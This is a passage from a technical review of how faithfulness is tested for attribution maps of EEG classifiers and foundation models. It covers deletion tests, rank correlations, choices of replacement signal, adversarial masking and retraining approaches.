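Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used real recordings for which the right answer is roughly known. The heart's electric field reaches the scalp, where it is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. In their 64-electrode layout, the closest is Iz, low on the back of the head, so the best signal for a network that detects heartbeats from EEG alone should be there.

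The EEG recordings came from people who wore ECG electrodes while exploring virtual-reality scenes. The ECG showed the time of each R-peak, the sharp spike that accompanies the heart's main contraction. The researchers marked a 20-millisecond window around each peak. They then trained LaBraM five times to predict whether each of the 800 time points in a four-second EEG recording fell inside such a window.

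LaBraM reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0 per cent, with little variation between runs, but it was still far from a usable heartbeat detector. Its F1 score of 0.171 implies that only about one in ten of the points it marked was near a peak, which is unsurprising because peaks take up so little of the recording. In all five runs, the LRP map concentrated relevance at Iz, and the maps were identical apart from flips of sign.

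The same study offers evidence that LRP does not simply favour Iz because it lies at the edge of the cap and close to the neck muscles. When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM on the same recordings to predict how excited people felt, the most consistent relevance was at central and right parietal electrodes, and Iz did not stand out. The map changed with the label while the recordings stayed the same, much as in the experiment with digits and shapes. Their LRP rule for the input layer also does not depend on the signal's amplitude, so a strong signal at Iz would not by itself produce a high score there.

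This makes the heartbeat control the best evidence so far that LRP can work on an EEG transformer, though it tests an easy case. We know from physics where the heart's signal is strongest, but the field reaches other electrodes too, and the network could have combined several of them. The researchers did not remove Iz to see whether the heartbeat detector failed, or run a second attribution method on this task, so it is unknown whether the plain gradient would have found Iz just as well. A single strong source at the edge of the cap is also easier to find than the weak, overlapping rhythms of imagined movement. The same researchers later used LRP on an imagined-movement task to argue that their networks relied on eye movements.

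## Deletion tests: removing channels in the order the map ranks them

In the heartbeat experiment, the expected channel was Iz, but for most tasks nobody knows in advance which channels a network uses. A deletion test doesn't need that knowledge. The researcher removes channels in order, starting with those that score highest on the map, and reruns the trained network. If the map is faithful, the output should fall faster than when channels are removed in random order.

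### The deletion curve and its scores

Ma and Wang set out the procedure for EEG foundation models. They rank the channels by attribution score and mask the top one, which means replacing its signal with a neutral value, here the channel's own mean. They record the network's output for the class in question, then mask the top two channels, the top three, and so on. Averaging the output over many trials gives a curve, where $F^{(k)}$ is the average output with the top $k$ channels masked. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how far the curve lies below its starting point on average:

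$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[F^{(0)} - F^{(k)}\right]$$

A fragile network will have a large AOPC whatever the order, so they subtract the value for random order:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{gain}} = \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{attr}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{rand}}$$

They also mask each channel alone, with all the others intact, and average the drop in output over $N$ trials. If $X_n$ is trial $n$ and $X_{n\setminus i}$ is the same trial with channel $i$ masked, the average drop for channel $i$ is

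$$\text{drop}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} f(X_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} f(X_{n\setminus i})$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ then compares the order of the channels' average attribution scores with the order of their drops. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ channels, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between channel $i$'s two ranks,

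$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

### An example with four channels

Suppose a network's output for "eyes closed" is 10 with all four channels intact. O1 contributes 4, O2 contributes 3, Cz contributes 2 and Fz contributes 1, and masking a channel removes its contribution. If a map ranks the channels in this order, the output goes from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0 as they are removed. The drops from the original output are 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AOPC is their mean, 7.5. In random order, each removal lowers the output by 2.5 on average, which gives an expected AOPC of 6.25. The map's gain over random order is 1.25, and $\rho$ is 1.

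Now suppose that O1 and O2 carry the same information. The network gets 7 points from the pair as long as either channel is intact, and Cz and Fz contribute 2 and 1 as before. Masking O1 alone costs nothing, and neither does masking O2 alone. Two maps of this network could look like this:

| Map | O1 | O2 | Cz | Fz | AOPC gain | $\rho$ with single-channel drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the joint effect of O1 and O2 equally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.71 | −0.78 |
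| Shows the effect of masking each channel alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.29 | 1.00 |

The scores rank the maps in opposite orders. The map with a perfect rank correlation does worse than random deletion because it ranks the most important pair last. The other map has a good gain, but its curve is flat at the start because removing O1 changes nothing until O2 is removed too. Volume conduction makes such redundancy common in scalp EEG, so researchers should report both scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a similar problem on a larger scale. It cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, so the best method by one metric was often the worst by another.

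The result also depends on which order the map's ranking is compared with. *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (2022) removes electrodes or frequency bands from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measures the area between the two curves. *EEG-MFTNet* (2026) makes the same comparison for gradient times input maps of a motor-imagery network. For imagined left-hand movement, deleting the top 60 per cent of electrodes lowered confidence from about 0.90 to just under 0.40, while deleting the least important ones had little effect. Beating the reverse order is easier than beating a random one. In the four-channel example without redundancy, least-relevant-first deletion has an AOPC of 5, so the gap to the map's own order is 2.5, twice the gain over random. *Cortical-SSM* (2025), also on motor imagery, uses the stricter random baseline. On 100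 samples from two datasets, its maps beat random order both for deletion and for insertion, which restores the top-ranked parts of the signal step by step.

A deletion score can be biased in the map's favour even when it includes a random baseline. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which evaluates networks that remove artefacts from EEG, subtracts the effect of random deletion from that of top-ranked deletion and then sets negative differences to zero. A meaningless map will sometimes beat random deletion by chance, and because its negative results count as zero instead of cancelling the positive ones, its expected score is above zero.

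### Seven methods on two convolutional networks

Cui, Yuan and colleagues ran one of the first broad deletion tests on EEG networks in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*. They applied seven attribution methods to EEGNet and to InterpretableCNN, a seven-layer ReLU network. The recordings covered four kinds of imagined movement, responses to correct and wrong feedback from a spelling device, and drowsiness during simulated driving. They evaluated the maps of 3,000 trials and compared them with maps of random numbers.

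The researchers deleted individual time points as well as whole channels by setting them to zero. In another test, they zeroed a short stretch of one randomly chosen channel, repeated this 100 times per trial, and correlated the stretches' total attribution scores with the resulting changes in the model's output.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLift did well on both tests. Deleting less than a tenth of the time points reduced the probability of the predicted class below 0.2 in every condition, and the median correlations for short stretches ranged from 0.4 to 1. The plain gradient, deconvolution (an early relative of guided backpropagation) and guided backpropagation usually did no better than random maps, and most of their median correlations were near zero.

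This is good evidence against using the plain gradient to measure reliance on EEG channels, and it agrees with the fMRI masking study by Thomas and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about differences among the four successful methods, because they all estimate the effect of the zeroing that the test performs. Two of them, LRP and gradient times input, are identical on InterpretableCNN.

The sign of the scores probably also contributed. Two of the three tasks have two classes, so a network with no information should give a probability near 0.5. A fall below 0.2 suggests that the deletion removed the evidence for the predicted class and left the evidence against it. Only signed scores can separate these two kinds of evidence. Cui and colleagues used absolute values for the plain gradient, so its ranking mixed them. A topographic map of absolute scores also mixes them, even if the signed scores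 behind it passed a deletion test.

Even the better methods were unreliable on single trials. In one misclassified trial, InterpretableCNN's map had its highest score at CP3, slightly behind the hand area of the motor cortex. Removing CP3 raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.98. If the map had been faithful, the probability would have fallen. EEGNet's map of the same trial looked similar, but removing the 7 per cent of the data it highlighted lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0. Inspecting the two maps would not have revealed how greatly they differed in faithfulness.

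Cui and colleagues therefore recommend printing the deletion results next to each single-trial map. For a misclassified trial, the researcher must also decide whether to record the output for the predicted class or the true one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists this among the choices that affect the result, along with the size of the deleted pieces and what replaces them.

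### Five foundation models

Ma and Wang applied six attribution methods to five foundation models. CBraMod, LaBraM, EEGPT and BIOT are transformers. EEGMamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary along the recording instead of comparing all tokens through attention. The methods were integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and LIME. GradientSHAP resembles integrated gradients but uses many baselines. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of one input.

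The first dataset has 19-channel recordings from 34 people with depression and 30 healthy controls. For CBraMod on the healthy class, integrated gradients reached a rank correlation of 0.981 with the single-channel drops, and the other methods except Grad-CAM reached at least 0.947. On the depressed class, the same five methods scored between 0.877 and 0.972. In both classes, the model's output fell faster when channels were deleted in the order integrated gradients ranked them than when they were deleted in random order.

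The best method was different for EEGMamba. On the healthy class, integrated gradients reached 0.532 and occlusion reached 0.911. On the depressed class, SHAP was best at 0.946 and integrated gradients reached 0.884. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

The second dataset contains normal and abnormal clinical EEGs from Temple University Hospital. Each cell below gives the rank correlation for the normal class, then for the abnormal class.

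| Model | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | SHAP | LIME | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.12 / 0.47 |
| EEGMamba | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| LaBraM | −0.15 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.26 |
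| EEGPT | 0.06 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.01 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.67 | Not computable |
| BIOT | −0.35 / 0.09 | −0.37 / −0.02 | −0.24 / −0.02 | 0.24 / 0.27 | −0.41 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.45 |

Only three of LaBraM's twelve correlations and two of BIOT's were statistically significant. Ma and Wang suggest this may be because these models performed worse on the task, since an attribution method can only find spatial patterns that the model has learned. That may be part of the reason, but even a poor classifier relies on something in its input, and a faithful map would show what. The channels may also be redundant. If removing any one of them hardly affects the output, their ranking by the size of the drop is mostly noise, and no map can match it.

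Ma and Wang describe their analysis as population-level, but they label the results for this dataset with one named person per class. If each class contains only one person's recording, the table is weak evidence of how the methods would rank for other patients.

The models also received different inputs. The channels listed for CBraMod, EEGMamba and BIOT are differences between neighbouring electrodes, such as F8−T4, while those for LaBraM and EEGPT are single electrodes. Masking one difference channel removes less than its name suggests. Masking F8−T4, for example, leaves the signal at F8 in Fp2−F8 and the signal at T4 in T4−T6.

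Occlusion has an advantage in this comparison because an occlusion map and the single-channel drops come from nearly the same operation. It scored higher than every other method on LaBraM and EEGPT in both classes, which may only reflect that similarity. But the attribution table has a separate score for each time segment of a channel, and the effects of masking the segments one by one need not add up to the effect of masking the whole channel. This might explain occlusion's score of −0.41 for BIOT on normal recordings. Ma and Wang still recommend it for that model.

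Integrated gradients shares some of this advantage if it uses the common zero baseline, which is close to the channel means that replace the masked signals. A different replacement can change the ranking of methods, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes for a comparison of six methods.

The significance tests assume that the channels are independent, but volume conduction gives neighbouring channels similar attribution scores and similar drops when removed. Nineteen channels therefore provide fewer than nineteen independent comparisons. A correlation of 0.98 is still convincing, but one of 0.55 is less convincing than its p-value suggests.

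Ma and Wang also average over trials before computing the correlation. They include only trials that the model classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, so the misleading CP3 trial, misclassified at 0.6, would not have qualified. Averaging can still hide errors among the trials that do qualify. If a network relied on O1 in half the trials and on O2 in the other half, and the map always highlighted the wrong one, the average map and the average drops would still agree perfectly. Computing $\rho$ for each trial and reporting the spread would reveal the problem.

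### Grad-CAM on transformers

Grad-CAM usually scored lowest in these tests. For CBraMod on the healthy class of the depression dataset, its rank correlation was −0.339, compared with 0.981 for integrated gradients on the same trials. Its correlation was −0.332 for EEGMamba, and Ma and Wang could not compute one for EEGPT on the hospital data.

Ma and Wang explain that Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose feature maps keep the layout of the image. A transformer has a token for each stretch of signal, but after several attention layers, a token that started as one second of signal from channel O1 also contains information from many other channels. Strong activity at that token is then no longer evidence that the O1 signal mattered.

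The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM probably adds to the problem. It sets negative scores to zero, so channels that count against a class can't rank below irrelevant ones. For CBraMod on the healthy class, integrated gradients gave negative scores to several frontal and central channels, meaning that their signals counted against "healthy" and masking them should raise the output. Grad-CAM's five highest-scoring channels included the frontal electrodes F4 and F8.

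There were exceptions. Grad-CAM reached 0.702 for CBraMod on the depressed class, though every other method did better. For BIOT on normal recordings it reached 0.653, the highest of the six methods. With so many combinations of model, class and method, a few high values may be due to chance, and Ma and Wang don't explain them. A researcher who wants to use Grad-CAM on a transformer should first test it on that model and class.

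Convolutional networks can cause the same difficulty if they merge the channels early. Šarčević and Frid found that Grad-CAM could show roughly when the signal relevant to their depression network occurred, but not precisely at which electrode, so they supplemented it with gradient times input. They report a Kendall correlation of 0.93 between the channel rankings of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. If the ranking labelled Grad-CAM came from gradient times input, this agreement is between two closely related methods.

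### Ranking time segments

Deletion tests can also remove stretches of time instead of channels. Ma and Wang did this for periodic epileptiform discharges, which are sharp waves that recur at regular intervals, replacing each masked segment with random noise of the same mean and variance. For CBraMod, four methods each had a rank correlation of 0.8, while occlusion had −0.7 and Grad-CAM −0.9. None of the six correlations for LaBraM was significant.

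CBraMod, EEGMamba and LaBraM divide these recordings into only five segments. Five segments can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of these give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would reach 0.8 about 7 per cent of the time. Four methods each score 0.8 for CBraMod, which Ma and Wang call moderate evidence of reliability. However, the methods are related and were all scored against the same five drops, so their results are not independent confirmations.

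With so few segments, some of the published significance levels are also too strong. SHAP's perfect correlation for EEGMamba is marked $p < 0.001$, but 2 of the 120 possible orders are perfect or perfectly reversed, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.017. CBraMod's correlation of −0.9 with Grad-CAM is marked $p < 0.05$, but the exact p-value is 0.083. The marks probably come from a standard approximation that fails for such small samples. The clearest result is for EEGPT, which has 15 segments and significant correlations of 0.686 for occlusion and 0.543 for GradientSHAP.

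The task may explain some of the weak scores. If a discharge recurs about once a second, every one-second segment contains similar evidence, and removing any one of them has little effect on the network. The segments may therefore have no true order of importance. Depression recordings at rest also have no fixed event, and Šarčević and Frid found their temporal attributions too unstable to interpret.

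### Five midline channels

A deletion test can also check a specific claim about a few electrodes. *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* (Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained to distinguish 29 young adults with elevated depressive symptoms from 73 with low symptoms. The area under its ROC curve was 0.82. GradientSHAP gave the highest scores to Fz, FCz, Cz, CPz and Pz, which run along the midline from the front of the head towards the back.

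Removing these five channels lowered the predicted probability of elevated symptoms by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. The difference was 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.17, p = 0.003). The average covers only the 21 of 29 participants with elevated symptoms whom the network classified correctly in its pooled predictions. The test therefore doesn't show what the network relied on when it missed someone or raised a false alarm.

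The random comparison rules out the objection that removing any five channels would have done the same damage. But the top five channels are neighbours, while five random ones are usually scattered over the head. The channels around a scattered channel still carry much of its signal after it is removed, whereas removing a whole strip also removes the closest substitutes for the channels in its middle. Removing any compact strip might therefore lower the probability by more than 0.06. Random sets of five adjacent channels would be a fairer comparison. Without it, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the map's ranking and how much from the shape of the region.

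Ramaiah and colleagues caution that deleting channels can produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, and that the test doesn't make the midline channels a marker of depression. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) similarly treats deletion scores for medical images as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of a map's quality.

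### When the important signal comes from the eyes

A deletion test shows whether the output depends on a signal but not where the signal came from. In the driving recordings, Cui and colleagues found a trial that the network correctly classified as alert, and the map highlighted rapid eye blinks in the frontal channels. When they removed the blinks, the network misclassified the trial. The map therefore passed the deletion test even though it had highlighted eye movements rather than brain activity.

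Whether this is a fault depends on what the network is for. People blink differently when they are drowsy, so a drowsiness alarm can reasonably use blinks, and removing them in preprocessing lowered accuracy by around 0.3 for one driver. In the spelling task, the network used blinks as evidence that the device had chosen the correct letter, possibly because people relaxed and blinked once they saw that letter. Cui and colleagues recommend removing those blinks, since the network was supposed to detect the brain's response to an error.

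## What to put in place of a removed signal

Many trained networks accept only one input size, so a removed channel has to be replaced with something. Cui and colleagues set deleted EEG channels to zero, and Ma and Wang replaced each channel with its own mean. Accuracy can then fall both because the network has lost the information in the channel and because the altered recording is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A deletion test usually reports one number that combines the two effects.

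### Two effects in one number

Suppose a network distinguishes imagined right-hand from left-hand movement by the signal power $P$ at three electrodes. It answers "right" when this score is positive:

$$\log_2 P_{C4} - \log_2 P_{C3} + 0.1\,(\log_2 P_{Fz} - 3)$$

The first two terms together equal +1 on every right-hand trial and −1 on every left-hand trial. The power at Fz varies between 4 and 16 whichever hand the person imagines moving, so the last term stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and the network classifies every trial correctly.

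If the researcher sets Fz to zero, its power is also zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so software typically substitutes a tiny floor value. With a floor of $10^{-6}$, the last term becomes −2.3, the score is negative on every trial, and the network always outputs "left". Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although Fz contained no information about the hand and normally made no difference to the output. If the researcher had instead used the Fz signal from another trial, accuracy would have stayed at 100 per cent.

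A network's reaction to an unusual input can even raise its accuracy. Širca and colleagues added white noise to every channel at about three times the signal's power. The noise cannot add information about the label, yet EEGNet's balanced accuracy on seizure detection rose by 9.6 percentage points. Results on this dataset vary widely between groups of patients, so some of the rise may be chance. Any rise beyond chance must have occurred because the noise shifted the network's outputs in a direction that happened to correct errors.

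### What each replacement keeps and destroys

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or the channel's mean | The number and order of channels | All variation over time |
| Amplitude-matched noise | The overall signal strength | Brain rhythms, waveforms and the correlation with neighbours |
| Line noise | The appearance of a disconnected electrode | Everything from the brain |
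| The same channel from another trial | Realistic amplitude, rhythms and artefacts | The link to this trial's label and to the other channels |
| Interpolation from neighbours | Whatever the neighbours share with the channel | Only what is unique to the channel |
| Removal | The remaining channels, unchanged | The usual size of the input |

**Zeros** and channel means are nearly the same thing in filtered EEG. Zeroing a channel may also leave its information in the recording. Širca and colleagues apply the average reference before they delete anything, which makes the channels add up to zero at every instant. Any single channel $k$ then satisfies

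$$x_k = -\sum_{j \neq k} x_j$$

so the other channels still determine it exactly. If several channels are missing, the rest determine only their sum. A network trained on intact recordings has no reason to compute this sum, but one trained on the altered recordings could learn to.

**Amplitude-matched noise** avoids replacing a channel with a flat line. Širca and colleagues filter white noise in the same way as the recordings and scale it to the median strength of the intact channels. They use it only when drawing attribution maps, since gradient times input gives a zeroed channel a score of zero however the network uses it. But the noise has equal power at all frequencies within the filter's range, whereas EEG is strongest at low frequencies. It is also independent between channels, whereas volume conduction makes the signals at neighbouring electrodes similar.

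When they filled the middle posterior region with this noise, the P300 maps were still focused on posterior areas. The networks may have used other posterior electrodes instead, or the attribution method may have assigned relevance to the noise itself. The maps also include only trials classified correctly and with confidence, so the clean and altered conditions may include different trials.

**Line noise** imitates the signal from a disconnected electrode, which in practice is rarely zero because the electrode picks up interference from lights and power lines at 50 or 60 Hz. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023), in *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, reasoned that this interference is so common that classifiers should learn to ignore it. Their network identified sleep stages from three channels, one each for EEG, eye movement and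 muscle activity. They replaced one channel at a time with zeros, or with a weak 50 Hz wave plus random noise, and counted the changes in classification.

Replacing channels with zeros and replacing them with line noise mostly ranked the channels in the same order. EEG mattered most for every stage except the lightest sleep, where eye movements mattered more. However, line noise often had a larger effect than zeros. Ellis and colleagues take this as support for replacements designed for this kind of recording, but the model could equally be reacting more strongly to the line noise itself, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

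The substitute signal also imitated line noise only loosely. The recordings had 100 samples a second, so a 50 Hz wave completes one cycle every two samples, and its samples alternate between two opposite values. If the wave starts at zero, all of its samples are zero and only the random noise remains. Line noise is also a poor choice for the networks in the study by Širca and colleagues, because the training data had passed through filters that suppress 50 and 60 Hz.

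**The same channel from another trial** has a natural waveform, but it may not match the neighbouring channels. Taking a whole region from one other trial keeps that region internally consistent, but not consistent with the electrodes around it. The donor trial may also contain evidence for the wrong class, so researchers should average over many donors. A realistic replacement can even do more damage than zeros. This happened with the forehead channel that cancelled eye noise, because the model subtracts the replacement signal from the motor channel as if it were the noise there.

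### When the replacement restores the signal

Interpolation often produces the most natural-looking recording, but it can restore information that the deletion was meant to remove. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace a deleted electrode's signal with a weighted average of its eight neighbours' signals, plus a little noise to limit this leakage. The four nearest neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each.

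Suppose all nine electrodes record the same signal with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.5. The weighted average of the neighbours keeps the whole signal, and the variance of its noise falls to

$$0.5\left(\frac{4}{36} + \frac{4}{144}\right) \approx 0.07$$

Apart from the small amount of noise that the researchers add, the interpolated signal in this example is cleaner than the electrode's original recording. Real neighbouring electrodes share less signal than these do, but interpolation can still restore some of what was deleted. A small drop in accuracy after interpolation is therefore weak evidence about whether a network relied on the electrode.

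Research on repairing damaged EEG suggests how much of a missing signal can be recovered from the remaining channels. *ZUNA* (2026) describes a generative model that fills in missing channels. On recordings with 255 channels, simple geometric interpolation was highly competitive with the model, because nearby channels largely determine the missing signal. Its successor, *ZUNA1.1* (2026), reports that learned reconstruction does substantially better than spherical splines, a standard interpolation method. It also tests the harder case of predicting a whole missing region from seven others.

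*TriRouter* (2026) decodes motor imagery with up to 90 per cent of the channels missing. Its reconstruction recovers the missing channels' power in each frequency band much more accurately than zero filling does. Band power distinguishes imagined movements, so the reconstruction would be a poor way to test whether a model relies on those channels. Generative models can also invent incorrect signals, as *ZUNA* warns, so an ablation that uses one may combine restored information with false evidence.

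### The same channels, zeroed and removed

Some networks need no replacement signal when a channel is removed. Širca and colleagues call a model variable-channel if it receives each channel's identity, as a learned code or a position in space, and can run on a subset of its training channels without padding or retraining. LaBraM, NeuroRVQ, REVE and BrainOmni meet this definition.

The researchers gave each channel a 50 per cent chance of deletion. They drew one set of channels per dataset and used it for every model and trial. They ran these four models twice, first with the selected channels set to zero and then with them left out. The table shows the average loss of balanced accuracy over eight datasets, in percentage points.

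| Model | Channels zeroed | Channels removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 12.8 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| LaBraM | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| REVE | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

This is the clearest measurement of the off-distribution problem in EEG foundation models. Zeroed channels contain no more information about the brain than missing ones, and the other channels are the same in both tests, so lost information can't explain the loss in the last column. That loss is more than half of each model's total under zeroing. Of the four models, BrainOmni lost the most when channels were zeroed but the second least, after LaBraM, when they were absent.

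The difference between zeroing channels and removing them is much larger on some tasks than on others. BrainOmni lost 19.1 points on the P300 with zeros and 0.3 with removal. On executed movement, NeuroRVQ lost 35.1 points with zeros and still lost 18.8 with removal, so the missing electrodes probably did matter there. REVE was an exception on the eyes task, where removal hurt more than zeros (8.7 points against 6.6). Removal doesn't isolate the effect of lost information either, because a network fine-tuned on the full set of channels can also do worse when the input has fewer channels than it was trained on.

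Zeros probably do damage because a transformer still turns a flat channel into tokens. These tokens take a share of the attention, and in LaBraM and NeuroRVQ they are also included in the average passed to the final classifier. If half the channels are zero and attention spreads evenly, half the attention goes to tokens with no signal. Removing a channel instead of zeroing it removes its tokens too. Širca and colleagues suggest that REVE may cope better with zeros because its pre-training hid 10 per cent of the channels.

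The size of the loss also depends on which channels the draw selected. In all the movement and motor-imagery datasets, the draw left both C3 and C4, the electrodes over the hand areas, in place. Another draw could have removed them and deprived the networks of much more information. Several draws per dataset would have shown how much the averages depend on the channels selected.

The removal test doesn't work for fixed-channel models. EEGNet, for example, can't accept an input with fewer channels because its spatial layer has one weight per electrode. Dropping the missing terms from that layer's weighted sum would give nearly the same result as setting them to zero, which suggests that zeros are a less unusual input for EEGNet than for a transformer. CBraMod receives no code identifying each channel and infers position from the channels' arrangement, so deleting one would change the apparent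 positions of others. Širca and colleagues acknowledge that no deletion procedure ranks all the models fairly, since zeros penalise variable-channel models and removal excludes the rest.

Better network design can make a model less sensitive to missing channels. Banville (2022) describes an attention module that sits before a network's first layer and learns to focus on good channels and ignore bad ones. Networks with this module matched ordinary networks on clean recordings and beat them by up to 29.4 per cent in accuracy when many channels were corrupt. The corrupted recordings therefore still contained some useful information that the ordinary networks failed to use.

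### Adversarial Information Masking

Hsieh and colleagues propose Adversarial Information Masking (AIM) as an alternative to zeros and interpolation. AIM replaces part of a recording with values from an adversarial copy, $x^{\text{adv}}$, designed to make the network misclassify. To make the copy, they add a small random disturbance to the original recording $x$ and then adjust it in ten steps. Each step moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's classification error. If the result is more than a distance $\epsilon$ from the original, they move it back within that limit. They choose $\epsilon$ so that replacing the entire recording reduces accuracy to about chance.

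To test an attribution map, they copy only the selected features from the adversarial version:

$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for selected features and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They replace features from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and average the gap in accuracy over $K$ steps:

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(x_k^{\text{least first}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_k^{\text{most first}})}{\mathrm{Acc}(x) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_{\text{all replaced}})}$$

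A map of random numbers should score zero, and Hsieh and colleagues interpret a larger score as a sign of bias from the replacement. They tested three convolutional networks on motor imagery, responses to errors, and responses to flickering lights. These are the average scores of random maps:

| Features replaced | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
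| Time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| Frequency bands | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

Zeros clearly did worst, while AIM and interpolation hardly differed. But the scores for zeros may not measure bias. The top and bottom channels in a random ranking are both random sets, so over enough draws the average gap between them should be zero for any replacement. On images, random maps scored only −0.001 with zeros. The higher EEG scores may mean that accuracy with zeros varies greatly between random sets, or that some other part of the procedure treats the two orders differently. Either would still be a reason to distrust small differences between maps in a zeroing test.

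The replacement had a much larger effect on which attribution method scored highest. For EEG channels, integrated gradients scored highest of ten methods when the removed signal was replaced with zeros (0.500) or by interpolation (0.166). With AIM, it scored 0.010, barely above a random map, and methods based on the size of the gradient scored highest, at about 0.137.

Much of this reversal arises because earlier deletion tests gave some methods an advantage. Integrated gradients and gradient times input estimate the effect of setting values to zero. An adversarial step of size $\epsilon$ instead increases the classification error $\mathcal{L}$ by about $\epsilon\,|\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_i|$, which is the absolute gradient multiplied by a constant. Each replacement therefore favours methods that estimate its effect.

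AIM thus measures something closer to sensitivity than to reliance. It also leaves the original signal in place, because the adversarial copy is the original plus a limited disturbance. Hsieh and colleagues describe the disturbance as strong enough to eliminate predictive information, but accuracy at chance shows only that this network fails on the altered recordings; another might still classify them correctly. AIM is therefore useful for finding where a network is easy to disrupt, but it doesn't show what happens when the information in a channel is gone.

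AIM made rankings of attribution methods more consistent. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the methods by deleting the most relevant features first, then by deleting the least relevant first. The two rankings agreed best with AIM in 17 of 27 EEG settings, with zeros in 6 and with interpolation in 4. For motor-imagery channels in EEGNet, the correlation between the rankings was 0.83 with AIM and −0.21 with zeros. The researchers caution that a consistent ranking can still be biased. They did not test transformers, so it is unclear how AIM would perform on EEG foundation models.

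### Retraining on the altered recordings

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues instead proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). They delete the features that a map ranks highest from every training and test example, train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy, then repeat this with larger and larger deletions. Because the new network was trained on such inputs, they are no longer off-distribution.

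However, the accuracy after retraining describes the new network, not the original one. Suppose O1 and O2 carry the same information and the original network uses only O1. Deleting O1 would sharply reduce that network's accuracy, but a new network would learn to use O2 and be just as accurate. O1 would appear unimportant under ROAR, and a map that correctly highlighted it would get a poor score.

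The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label. If a map leads the researcher to delete C4 on left-hand trials and C3 on right-hand trials, the new network could reach 100 per cent accuracy from which channel is flat, without using any brain signal. Deleting the same channels on every trial avoids this problem but no longer tests maps of individual trials.

*CodeBrain* (2025) also retrains on incomplete EEG recordings, but masks channels at random instead of by a map's ranking. The researchers masked 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent of the channels while fine-tuning two foundation models on two datasets. On one dataset, the CodeBrain model with a quarter of its channels masked performed almost as well as CBraMod with all of them. The researchers present this as robustness to channel failure, but it is better evidence about choosing a smaller cap before training than about an electrode failing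 during use, when the model can't be retrained.

### Comparing results from different replacements

A loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the signal. With the same half of its channels missing, BrainOmni loses 12.8 points under one replacement and 2.4 under another. If two papers reported these losses without naming the replacements, their findings could seem to conflict. Papers should therefore state the replacement next to the result, and readers should not combine losses from different replacements in one ranking.

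When researchers try several replacements on the same channels, the smallest drop in accuracy is often the most informative, provided that the replacement contains no information from those channels. If the network stays accurate with such a replacement, the remaining channels are enough for it, and a larger drop with zeros mostly reflects its reaction to the zeros. With interpolation, a small drop is less informative because it may only mean that the neighbouring channels restored the signal. A large drop suggests that the network depended on something those neighbours could not supply, or that it reacted badly to the interpolated signal.

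Comparisons within one network are safer than comparisons between networks, because the same network is more likely to respond similarly to different replacements. If its accuracy falls more when one set of channels is disrupted than when another is, whether the channels are set to zero, replaced with noise or removed, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the replacement. Rankings of different networks are less stable. REVE lost the least accuracy of six networks when channels were set to zero, but the most when Širca and colleagues added strong white noise to every channel.

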